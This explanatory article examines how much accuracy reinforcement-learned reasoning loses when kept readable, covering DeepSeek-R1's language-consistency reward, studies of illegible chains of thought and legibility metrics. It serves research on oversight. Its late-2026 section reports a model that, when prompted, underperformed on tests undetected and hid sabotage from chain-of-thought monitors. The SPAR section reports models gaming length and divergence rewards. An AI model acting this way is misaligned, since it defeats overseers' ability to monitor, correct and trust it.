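# The accuracy cost of keeping reinforcement-learned reasoning readable

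## What does it mean to say that readable reasoning costs accuracy?

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while working toward an answer. On a word problem, for example, the model writes intermediate sums and tries an approach, sometimes abandoning it, before stating a result. Writing out the steps makes models more accurate on multi-step problems. It also leaves a record that people can read, which researchers rely on to catch a model's mistakes or misconduct.

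Developers strengthen this habit with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and an update to the model makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a program can check the answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a simple version for grade-school mathematics. The model writes four solutions to a problem. A script extracts the final answer from each and scores it 1.0 if it is mathematically equivalent to the known answer and 0.0 otherwise. The update then makes solutions that scored higher than the others on the same problem more likely, including the reasoning written in them.

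This kind of score is an outcome reward, meaning it depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The clarity of the text between question and answer does not affect it. Kim and Lee do add a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which indirectly but weakly keeps the prose close to that model's. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from rewards of this kind, mixed languages in its chains of thought.

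Step supervision instead rewards individual reasoning steps that a person or another model judges to be good. If a solution contains two arithmetic slips that cancel out, outcome reward gives it full marks, while step supervision penalises both slips. But judges can only mark steps they can read. If outcome training pushes a model toward unreadable text, anyone who wants to supervise its steps has to keep the text readable and accept any accuracy lost by doing so.

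### Four properties that "readable" can refer to

Legibility is how easily a specified reader, human or model, can follow a piece of reasoning and spot its errors. The reader must be specified because researchers have not settled on one. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found that earlier work defined legibility by whether weak verifiers can reject bad answers, whether a human can follow the text, or whether the text contains meaningless passages. They add a new measure: whether a weaker model can finish the problem when it sees only the opening part of the reasoning.

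Checkability is stricter. It concerns a prover, the model that writes solutions, and a verifier, usually a weaker model, that judges whether they are correct. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines checkability by two conditions. In these conditions, v(x, z) is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, on solution z to problem x.

- Completeness: on every problem x the prover's solution is correct, and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
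- Soundness: v(x, z) = 0 for every incorrect z that any model of the prover's family could write, including a model whose whole aim is to fool the verifier.

No real pair of models meets these conditions exactly, so Kirchner and colleagues look for a high acceptance rate on good solutions and a low one on deceptive solutions. Kim and Lee object that completeness, as stated, requires the prover to be right every time, which makes accuracy part of the definition of checkability. They require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct. Their version is better for studying how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning is kept readable, because it separates accuracy from checkability, so a model can be perfectly checkable and still often wrong.

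Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a property of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, such as whether the model is cheating on a test or was swayed by a hint in the question. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, call a behaviour monitorable for a given class of monitors when a monitor in that class detects it in new cases more accurately than a baseline does. A behaviour can therefore be monitorable for one class of monitors but not for another, even when the text is the same.

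Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. For a single step to be faithful, Li and colleagues require that the model's internal activations encode what the step states and that this encoding contribute causally to the output. Nobody can observe the whole computation directly, so most tests examine the model's behaviour. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a predictor reads a model's answer and reasoning on one question, then guesses the model's answer to a slightly altered version. The faithfulness score is based on how much the reasoning improves the guess.

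A small example shows how the four properties differ. Its first half comes from the grading instructions in Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A user asks in English for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. The model works through Pythagoras's theorem in German and answers 5. The reasoning is illegible to a user who doesn't read German. A verifier that reads German can confirm every line and would reject a version with a false line, so the solution is checkable. Now suppose the model had recalled the 3-4-5 triangle from its training data and written the derivation afterwards. The text would then be unfaithful, and a monitor meant to flag recalled answers would miss this one even if it read German perfectly. Translating the reasoning into English would make it legible to the user but would not change the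 other three properties.

Similar gaps turn up in real systems. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three language models to assess another model's analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 held-out analyses by one model, the jury's exact verdicts were right 42% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, the model explained in clear English how a particular character would make a program overflow its memory. All three judges accepted the explanation, but human reviewers found the mechanism impossible. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as legible but its monitorability as "more challenging compared to past models".

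Two different training constraints can both be called readability. One keeps the chain of thought in English, which makes it partly legible. The other requires it to convince a sceptical verifier, which is meant to make it checkable. There is no reason to expect the two to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

### How researchers score legibility

The most direct way to measure readability is to have people judge solutions. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 paid trainers solutions to grade-school problems, with 45 seconds to decide whether each was correct. They recorded how often the trainers were right and how long they took, and gathered 15,983 judgements after dropping four people who did no better than chance. This method tests whether a reader catches errors, which is what matters most for oversight. But it is slow, and the results are easily contaminated. In an earlier pilot, ten trainers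 saw solutions from successive stages of the model's training in order over a month, and the team suspects that practice or fatigue affected the results.

A cheaper method is to have a language model do the grading. Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wrote a prompt that any capable model can use to grade a chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. For legibility, 0 means gibberish or text entirely in a different language from the question; 2 means that parts make no sense or that languages are mixed; and 4 means that a person with the user's language skills can follow all of it unaided. Wrong turns do not lower the legibility mark if the reader can follow them. Coverage measures whether the text contains every step a person would need to reach the same answer. The German derivation above gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A chain containing only "I must compute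 sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage.

To test the grader, the team deliberately damaged good chains of thought. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language lowered the legibility score to half the maximum or less, and deleting steps lowered the coverage score. On undamaged reasoning from five 2025 models, average legibility was between 97% and 100% of the maximum. Scores this close to the maximum can be used to detect a collapse in legibility but are of little use for measuring small differences. They also depend on the grader. Qwen3 235B scored 97.3% with one Gemini model as grader and 93.6% with another.

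The method also counts only hard problems that the model answered correctly, so that confused reasoning is not mistaken for illegible reasoning. This is sensible for tracking a model over time, but it leaves out wrong answers, where a reader most needs to see the error. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, human judges lost the most accuracy on questions that the model could not reliably solve. Emmons and colleagues advise against using the scores as a training reward, because a model would learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly.

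Counting words takes even less computation. The language-consistency reward that DeepSeek used is the proportion of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. A script can compute it millions of times during training, and the result is hard to dispute. However, it doesn't measure whether the text makes sense. One way Emmons and colleagues damaged their test texts was to replace words with random ones while keeping the grammar, and such text would still get a full score on a count by language. In the July 2026 version of their proposal, Davies and Bearman asked developers to publish the share of reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in human language. Within a few months they revised it to ask for the 0–4 legibility mark instead.

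### Four ways to state the cost

The word "tax" for this kind of loss comes from "alignment tax", an older term for any extra cost of making an AI system behave as intended. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided it into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022): lost performance, the money and effort of development, and delay before release. The performance tax is the amount by which the aligned model scores below the unaligned one on some capability. It can be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises scores. Two years later, Kirchner and colleagues, including Leike, introduced the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy their model lost by having to be checkable, and cited his post for the idea.

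Applied to reasoning, the legibility tax is

A_free − A_constrained

where A_free is accuracy after training for correct answers alone and A_constrained is accuracy after the same training with a readability constraint added. Accuracy here usually means pass@1, the average over single sampled answers, as opposed to a majority vote over many.

For the training to count as the same, both runs should start from the same model and use the same problems for the same number of steps. Otherwise the difference in accuracy also reflects whatever else changed. Comparisons of finished models have this problem. Across 12 open models, Roytburg and colleagues found that more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped weaker models less (a correlation of −0.39), but those models differ in size, data and maker, so the correlation doesn't measure how much improving one property reduces the other.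 Even an experiment designed to make the comparison can have this problem. Kirchner and colleagues' legible model got roughly 60% of problems right, against 80% for the unconstrained one, but they acknowledge that they used different stopping rules for different training schemes. They add that they could have stopped the unconstrained run earlier, when it was less accurate and more legible, and that they knew of no principled way to choose that point, so A_free depends partly on when the experimenters decide to stop.

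A difference in percentage points can be restated in three other ways, one of which needs a third number, A_start, the accuracy before reinforcement learning began. In an invented example, a model starts at 80%, reaches 95% when trained only for correct answers, and reaches 90% when its reasoning must also stay readable. The last column of the table applies the same formulas to a harder invented test, where the three accuracies are 10%, 40% and 35%.

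| Measure | Formula | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in points | A_free − A_constrained | 5 points | 5 points |
| Relative loss | (A_free − A_constrained) / A_free | 5.3% | 12.5% |
| Ratio of error rates | (1 − A_constrained) / (1 − A_free) | 2.0 | 1.08 |
| Share of gain forgone | (A_free − A_constrained) / (A_free − A_start) | 33% | 17% |

On the easier test, a developer could truthfully report that readable reasoning keeps about 95% of the model's accuracy, and a critic could truthfully report that it doubles the number of wrong answers or loses a third of the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning. Which test shows the larger loss also depends on the measure. It is the harder test by relative loss, but the easier one by error ratio or share of gain lost.

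The best measure depends on its purpose. Someone who will act on the model's answers cares about errors, so the error ratio is more useful when accuracy is near the top of the scale. The share of gain forgone is more useful for judging a training method. The starting model in these experiments is often fairly readable already, so the realistic alternative to a constraint that lowers accuracy is to do less reinforcement learning, or none, and the share shows how much of the benefit of that training remains. But if outcome training gained only two or three points, even a trivial loss is a large fraction of the gain, and the share exceeds 100% if the constrained model ends up below its starting point. The share also depends on which starting point is used. Some developers fine-tune a model on readable worked examples before reinforcement learning, a stage known as a cold start, and measuring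 the gain from before or after that stage gives different results.

Chance also affects the measured loss. Suppose the easier test has 200 problems and each model answers every problem once. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the five-point difference is about 2.6 points, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to ten points. The share of gain forgone is subject to that uncertainty and also to the uncertainty in A_start.

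Leike thought the size of a tolerable tax depended on the use. He preferred to measure the tax by the extra computing a model needs when answering to recover the lost performance, so a model that must always make two attempts and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. He wrote that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers would move to a cheaper rival. For AI systems doing alignment research, he thought a tax of ten or even a hundred times could be acceptable.

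## Why does training on answers alone make reasoning hard to read, and does the unreadable text help?

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only learned to predict text from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek skipped the cold start on worked examples because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

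R1-Zero was trained with two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known answer or, for programming problems, whether the code passed a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, separate from the answer. Neither reward depended on what the model wrote between the tags.

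Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought grew to thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. But the chains were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. Kirchner and colleagues similarly found that their prover's solutions became unintelligible when they trained it for correctness alone.

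### What the reward leaves out

The simplest explanation is that nothing in the reward favours readable text. DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. An attempt with reward r gets an "advantage" of

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 have the right format. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If one of the four correct attempts switches into Chinese halfway through, it has the same advantage as the three written entirely in English. The update makes its whole text more likely, including the switch.

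R1-Zero's training included a small KL penalty, which discouraged the model from drifting away from a reference model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) In Kim and Lee's experiment, a similar penalty tied the model to its starting point. DeepSeek instead replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, to leave the model room to explore over thousands of steps. The penalty therefore limited how far the model could move within 400 steps but did not tie it to its original way of writing.

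This explains why training doesn't penalise drift towards unreadable text, but not why the drift happens. A model trained on human text starts with a strong tendency to write as people do. If readable and unreadable attempts were correct equally often, the advantages would on average favour neither. So either unreadable text accompanies correct answers more often than readable text does, or random changes accumulate because nothing removes them.

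### The languages of the base model

DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero mixed languages because its base model's training data were mostly Chinese and English. Each question used in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was also in either Chinese or English.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, compared models from two families at different stages of training. They gave each model 500 competition mathematics problems in Chinese and in English, and counted how often its text changed language, ignoring formulas. The table shows their results for the Chinese versions. The QwQ models are reasoning models built on Qwen2.5.

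| Model | Training after text prediction | Problems with a language switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Worked examples and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes outcome rewards | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes outcome rewards | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Worked examples and human preferences | 8.4% | 0.08% |
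| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome and format rewards only | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Includes outcome rewards and a language-consistency reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

Models within a family learned from much the same bilingual text but differ greatly in how often they mix languages, so the base model's languages can't be the whole explanation. Those languages do seem to affect the direction of the switch. None of these models switched on more than 0.6% of the English versions of the problems, so nearly all the mixing was Chinese reasoning that moved into English.

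R1-Zero does not fit this pattern well. It switched languages on fewer problems than R1, even though DeepSeek had added a language-consistency reward to R1's training to reduce mixing. Li, Xin and colleagues suggest that their sampling method may be responsible, because always taking the most probable next token suppresses rare behaviour. The result also depends on the measure, since the share of tokens outside Chinese was about twice as large for R1-Zero as for R1.

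The team examined successive versions of a smaller model, Tina-Open-RS1, saved during reinforcement learning, and found that language mixing increased as training went on. Among attempts at the same problem, those that mixed languages were correct more often than those that didn't, so GRPO reinforced mixing. This gives the missing reason why training would favour odd text, at least for language mixing. It does not prove that switching languages caused the correct answers, because the update reinforces anything that accompanies them, whether or not it helped.

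Switching languages might help a model by letting it use shorter or more precise terms. Li, Xin and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview often switched for a single word or phrase. For example, the English word "undefined" is one token and has a precise mathematical meaning, while the two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. The model also switched to English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "Final Answer". It sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck, but often still failed to solve the problem.

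*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) examined more than 80,000 chains of thought. Correct answers were associated with reasoning mostly in English and with language switches that preserved the meaning, while frequent switching was associated with wrong answers. A model might switch often because it is already failing, so these associations don't show what would happen if it stopped switching. Tests that restrict a model to one language address this more directly, but their results are mixed.

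### Jose's study of illegible reasoning

Mixing two languages does not explain reasoning that makes no sense in either of them. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose looked for such text in 14 models as they answered GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two smaller models trained to imitate R1.

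A language model graded the chains of thought, giving higher scores to less legible text. To see how legibility changed within a chain, Jose split chains into pieces of about 5,000 characters and had each graded separately. A piece with a score of 3 might contain some condensed phrasing, while text above 5 was difficult to monitor. In one of R1's chains, about a chemical reaction of a labelled bromobenzene, the early pieces are ordinary working in English. Later, the name "Sibelius" appears in the middle of a sentence about a benzene ring. In the last piece, which scored 8, the model states its answer in a stream of unrelated words.

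Jose found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote illegible chains of thought, with nonsensical phrases, random words and characters from other scripts, but then wrote the final response in fully coherent prose. The Claude models' chains were much more legible. Qwen3 also produced some illegible chains, but its result is harder to interpret because its developers fine-tuned it on clean chains of thought twice, once after a stage of reinforcement learning.

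DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning caused the change. The role of model size is less clear. According to the study's abstract, larger models trained in the same way tended to be less legible, but Jose has also described legibility as mostly uncorrelated with size. Ten reasoning models from a few developers are too few to settle whether size matters.

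Chains became less legible as they went on, and harder questions produced less legible chains even after adjusting for length. This is bad for oversight, since people most need to follow the reasoning on hard problems. These results also fit R1-Zero's history, in which training made the chains much longer.

#### The 53% drop

Jose then tested whether the illegible text affected QwQ's answers. He cut each chain at the point where its score reached 6, gave the legible opening to another copy of QwQ, and closed the reasoning section so that the copy had to answer at once. Jose reports that this reduced accuracy by 53%, and has also described the result as a 36% increase in incorrect answers. Both figures would fit a fall from about 68% correct to 32% if the 53% is relative and the 36% means percentage points, or a fall from about 40% to 19% if both are relative.

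Jose measured this drop by interrupting a single model, QwQ, which had learned to reason at length without restriction. The test gave QwQ no chance to learn a readable way of doing the remaining work. The drop is therefore not a legibility tax, which is measured by comparing two trained models.

The cut also removed everything after it, including any clear sentences and any progress towards the answer. A readable chain would lose accuracy too if it were stopped partway through. To find out how much of the drop came from stopping early, one could cut readable chains of similar length at similar points, on questions of similar difficulty. Matching difficulty matters because illegible chains are more common on harder questions.

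Cutting useless text from the model's reasoning could still lower accuracy somewhat, because the model would be answering from text unlike what it normally produces. Jose expected some loss from this effect and, for scale, points to earlier work in which models that learned from paraphrased reasoning performed about 3–4% worse. That figure is closer to the loss from changing the wording while keeping the content, although the original reasoning in that work was not gibberish.

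#### Does illegible reasoning work better?

In a more direct test, Jose sampled 100 QwQ chains for each question and checked whether legibility predicted a correct answer. More legible chains did better on some questions and worse on others, and the average correlation was close to zero (0.061). Comparing chains for the same question removes the effect of its difficulty, but it can't rule out a small benefit from the unreadable text. A model might write such text mainly when an attempt is going badly, and the poor start could then hide the benefit.

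Jose considers three explanations for illegible reasoning:

- The text is a meaningless by-product of unstable training.
- The text is vestigial. The odd words do not contain the reasoning, but training reinforced them alongside correct answers, and writing them now helps to trigger the next useful step.
- The text is steganographic, meaning that the model has learned to compress or hide information in words that look like nonsense to a reader.

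He thinks steganography is unlikely, because a more powerful private language should make illegible chains more accurate than legible ones. He also doubts that the text is entirely meaningless, because accuracy fell so much when he removed it. But that inference is weak, because he also removed unfinished work along with the strange words.

The vestigial explanation has some support from research on which tokens matter in training. In one experiment that Jose cites, researchers ignored the 80% of tokens the model was most certain about, and performance sometimes improved. The tokens that mattered most tended to connect one line of reasoning to the next. If training acts mainly on these, the surrounding text could deteriorate without affecting accuracy much.

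Jose concludes that reinforcement learning probably does produce illegible text that models use, but that readable text may work about as well. He therefore expects that models can be trained to reason legibly without losing much accuracy. Claude's strong performance with readable reasoning supports this view, though he notes that Claude may have had less reinforcement learning for long reasoning than the other models.

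### Attempts to produce illegible reasoning on purpose

A group in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, an AI safety research programme, tried to produce useful but illegible reasoning under controlled conditions. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes their experiments on two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that had been trained to imitate R1. The group trained them further with GRPO on mathematics problems, many at grade-school level, and had another language model rate the readability of their reasoning from 0 to 100.

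Temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, had the largest effect. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small extra reward for unpredictable text, several runs produced more and more strange tokens while accuracy rose or stayed level. On the grade-school problems, runs at 1.3 or without the extra reward produced little or no strange text. When the group trained on a larger and harder set of problems at 1.5, nonsense appeared even without the extra reward, and it persisted when they later sampled at a normal temperature. Some of the same odd tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in separate training runs.

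But the unreadable text did not seem to help the model solve problems. In one problem, a girl who earns $80 a week babysitting wants to buy an $800 phone and can trade in her old one for $240. The model has to find how many weeks she must babysit. Its text is full of code fragments and words from several scripts, but between them the model works in plain English, subtracting 240 from 800 to get 560 and dividing by 80 to get 7.

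This example shows another problem with cutting a chain where it becomes illegible. The first burst of nonsense comes before the subtraction, so a cut there would delete all the arithmetic. Any fall in accuracy would come from losing the readable text around the nonsense, but it would look like evidence that the nonsense was useful. Jose noticed relevant words inside highly illegible passages too, so some of his 53% could have the same cause.

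The SPAR group also reversed the KL penalty, rewarding the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The model usually solved the problem in clear English and then added a long string of repeated symbols, which earned the extra reward without affecting the answer. At a low temperature of 0.3, some models stayed fully legible even with the reversed penalty.

The group had hoped that limits on length would force the model to compress its reasoning into a dense shorthand. They rewarded correct answers and subtracted a penalty for missing a target length:

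- With a mix of 10-token and 500-token targets, responses to the 10-token problems fell only to about 270 tokens. Accuracy was 86.5% on these and 88.8% on the 500-token problems.
- With a target of 50 tokens throughout a longer run, the model largely stopped calculating. It learned to hit the length exactly and guess the answer.
- With targets that shrank during training, responses averaged about 180 tokens. Accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, although the text was still generally legible.

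In these runs the model lost accuracy by reasoning less, and no efficient private code took the place of the missing steps.

A reader who replied to the report described an opposite result. He had trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to forecast events and rewarded it for keeping its reasoning within 200 tokens of a 1,000-token target. The language became strange, and a target of around 1,600 tokens produced gibberish. With a looser target of 600 tokens, give or take 400, the reasoning looked normal. He had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the model had been shortening its reasoning because the task was too hard for it to reason productively, and that it may have added filler when rewarded for writing more.

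The SPAR results support the view that strange text can be harmless residue, but they don't show that this is true of larger models. The problems were mostly easy, and the temperature and reversed-penalty settings were unlike normal training. Another reader predicted that a model trained for longer would start to use its gibberish simply because it was there. As a better test than cutting chains, the SPAR group propose training one copy of the original model on the strange outputs unchanged and another on the same outputs with the gibberish deleted. If the second copy performed as well as the first, the gibberish would be unnecessary.

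### When people and models prefer different text

Some text that people dislike may still be useful to a model for ordinary reasons. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared how readable different kinds of reasoning are with how useful they are as training data. They fine-tuned four small models to answer questions about which events in a person's life overlapped in time. The training data paired correct answers with one of four kinds of reasoning: R1's original chains, short summaries of them, explanations written after the fact, or brief traces that a program generated by rule. They also showed these texts to 100 people, 25 for each kind, and asked them to rate statements from 1 to 5.

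R1's chains were the best training data for three of the four models, but participants found them the least helpful for understanding the conclusion. They gave R1's chains an average helpfulness score of 3.31, the explanations 4.29, the summaries 4.53 and the rule-generated traces 4.86. They also found R1's chains far more mentally demanding, with a score of 4.65 against 2.31 for the rule-generated traces, which were the worst of the four kinds of training data.

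This experiment does not measure the accuracy cost of readability. The summaries had a limit of 100 words, and the rule-generated traces named only the type of question and the relevant facts. Both left out intermediate work in R1's chains, so a model could have learned less from them regardless of their style. A fairer comparison would rewrite R1's chains in clearer language while keeping all their steps. The experiment also used imitation, without reinforcement learning.

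Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on deliberately wrong reasoning followed by the right answer, to test whether the content of the reasoning matters. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 63.9% accuracy after training on wrong reasoning, compared with 52.9% on correct reasoning and 60.3% on no reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model instead did best with no reasoning (82.9%), followed by correct reasoning (82.0%) and wrong reasoning (79.3%). Neither kind of reasoning made much difference to the larger model, so this task is a poor guide to hard mathematics, where models need the intermediate steps.

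Roytburg and colleagues also found a case where text that is tiring to read helped models. R1's chains were among the longest and most repetitive, but it ranked third of 12 on their measure of how much a chain's opening helps weaker models. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote concise chains but ranked eleventh, so shorter text is not necessarily more legible to an automated judge. Long-winded reasoning can be unpleasant for people to read and still include steps that a weaker model needs.

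### Frontier models in late 2026

There is little public evidence about the newest models, partly because outsiders rarely see their full reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because the companies' interfaces returned only summaries, which can be clear even when the original reasoning is not.

The SPAR group note that earlier samples from OpenAI's o3 used words such as "vantage", "marinade" and "watchers" oddly. Emmons and colleagues' near-perfect legibility scores also came from 2025 models, and only from correct answers.

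Google DeepMind reported a decline in monitorability for Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI states in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence of steganographic reasoning. It also notes that the results come largely from these adversarial tests and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

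The decline that OpenAI reports for Astra concerns what the model leaves out of its reasoning, and does not mean that the text has become gibberish. A constraint on language or style would do little about these omissions, though it would address much of what made R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read.

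## What did DeepSeek's language-consistency reward cost?

DeepSeek used a language-consistency reward when it trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, and reports that the reward caused a "slight degradation" in performance. Its evidence is one experiment with a much smaller model, whose mathematics scores stayed about the same while its coding scores fell slightly. On the four mathematics, science and programming tests compared below, R1 scores between 9 points lower and 16 points higher than R1-Zero, but the two models differ in much more than the language of their reasoning.

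### How the reward changes the updates

DeepSeek adds the language-consistency reward directly to the other rewards. It is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, presumably the language of the question. Without the format reward, a correct answer scores 1 plus up to 1 for language, and a wrong answer scores only the language part. A correct answer reasoned entirely in the wrong language would therefore score 1, the same as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the right one. Chains of thought rarely stray that far, so correctness usually outweighs language.

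GRPO then turns each total reward into an advantage relative to the rest of the group. The table shows an invented group of four attempts at one question, with totals of 2.0, 1.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Their mean is 1.4 and their standard deviation is about 0.51.

| Attempt | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage without the language reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all in the target language | 2.0 | +1.18 | +1 |
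| Correct, 80% in the target language | 1.8 | +0.78 | +1 |
| Wrong, all in the target language | 1.0 | −0.78 | −1 |
| Wrong, 80% in the target language | 0.8 | −1.18 | −1 |

Correctness affects the update more than language consistency does here. The update still makes the correct mixed-language attempt more likely, though less strongly than before, and the wrong single-language attempt less likely. Averaged over the group, single-language attempts have an advantage of about +0.2 and mixed-language attempts about −0.2, compared with about +1 for right answers and about −1 for wrong ones.

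Now suppose all four attempts are correct and score 2.0, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.8. The mean is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. These advantages come entirely from the language reward, whose effect is about five times as large as in the first group. Without it, all four attempts would have scored the same and the group would have had no effect on the model.

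When the attempts in a group are all right or all wrong, the size of the difference in language hardly matters. If two attempts were entirely in the target language and two were 99% in it, the advantages would still be +1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation puts any gap on the same scale. Groups in which every attempt is right become more common as a model masters its training questions. With 16 attempts per question, as in DeepSeek's training, a model that is right 95% of the time on a question will get all 16 right about 44% of the time.

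The reward could therefore lower accuracy in two ways. It weakens the reinforcement of correct attempts that mix languages, which matters if mixing helps the model. It also adds updates unrelated to correctness, which could change the model's reasoning in unplanned ways, for example by favouring simpler approaches that are easier to express in one language. The arithmetic doesn't show how large either effect is.

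### The experiment behind "slight degradation"

The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* mentions experiments that found a slight loss, but gives no data. DeepSeek published the evidence later that year with the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning for about 5,000 steps with the language-consistency reward and again without it. This kind of experiment, which removes one component of a system to see its effect, is called an ablation.

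DeepSeek measured the "slight degradation" on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and had learned to reason by imitating worked examples. R1 itself has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek reports no run of it without the language reward, though a reader of the main text could easily take the phrase to describe a measurement of R1.

The 7B model's language consistency gradually declined without the reward but stayed stable throughout with it. With the reward, accuracy was comparable on AIME, the mathematics competition, and slightly lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-competition problems.

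DeepSeek shows these results as curves and gives no final scores, so the size of the coding loss is uncertain. The labelled axis for LiveCodeBench runs from 38% to 50%, so the curves can't be more than about 12 points apart. The real gap is probably much smaller, since that range also covers the model's improvement during training and DeepSeek calls the loss slight. The AIME axis runs from 45% to 62.5%, so "comparable" scores could differ by a point or two.

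Even a small loss could be a noticeable share of the gain from training. DeepSeek had reported that the released 7B model scored 37.6% on LiveCodeBench. If the run without the language reward started there and ended near 50%, it gained about 12 points. A one-point loss would then be about 8% of the gain, and a two-point loss about 16%.

Differences of this size are hard to interpret because they could be due to chance. The figure has one curve for each condition, so it does not show how much two training runs under the same condition would differ. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. In its main evaluations, DeepSeek reduced the noise in each model's score by averaging 64 answers per problem on AIME and 8 on LiveCodeBench, but this does not remove the variation between training runs.

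#### A mild constraint on an already readable model

The axis for language consistency runs from 0.86 to 1.00, so even without the reward, at least about 86% of the words stayed in the target language. The reward corrected a modest drift, and any loss of accuracy came from that correction. Making a model like R1-Zero readable from scratch might reduce accuracy by a larger or smaller amount.

The 7B model had also learned from readable text before the experiment began, although DeepSeek's descriptions of its training differ. In describing the ablation, DeepSeek says it trained the model on R1's cold-start data, a set of thousands of examples. Elsewhere, it says it trained the released model of the same name on a later set of about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek filtered both sets to remove mixed languages.

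The choice of languages matters too, since DeepSeek's training questions were in the two languages its models handle best. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested the same 7B model on mathematics problems in eight languages at four levels of difficulty. The model kept its reasoning in the language of the question for English and Chinese, but often failed to do so for Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu. Holding the model to Swahili would require a much larger change than holding it to English, and DeepSeek's ablation doesn't measure how much accuracy the model would lose as a result.

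DeepSeek does not explain why coding scores fell more than mathematics scores. The way the reward counts words may be one reason. Programming keywords and variable names are mostly English, so a model that works through code while answering a Chinese question might lose reward for text that a Chinese programmer would normally write. If so, part of the coding loss comes from a crude measure of readability, and a better word count could avoid it. The coding loss could also be noise.

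### How DeepSeek rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning

The language reward was one of the steps DeepSeek took to make R1 readable. The cold start came first and changed the text far more. DeepSeek's reasons were mainly commercial, as it thought users would find the reasoning more engaging if it sounded like a person thinking aloud.

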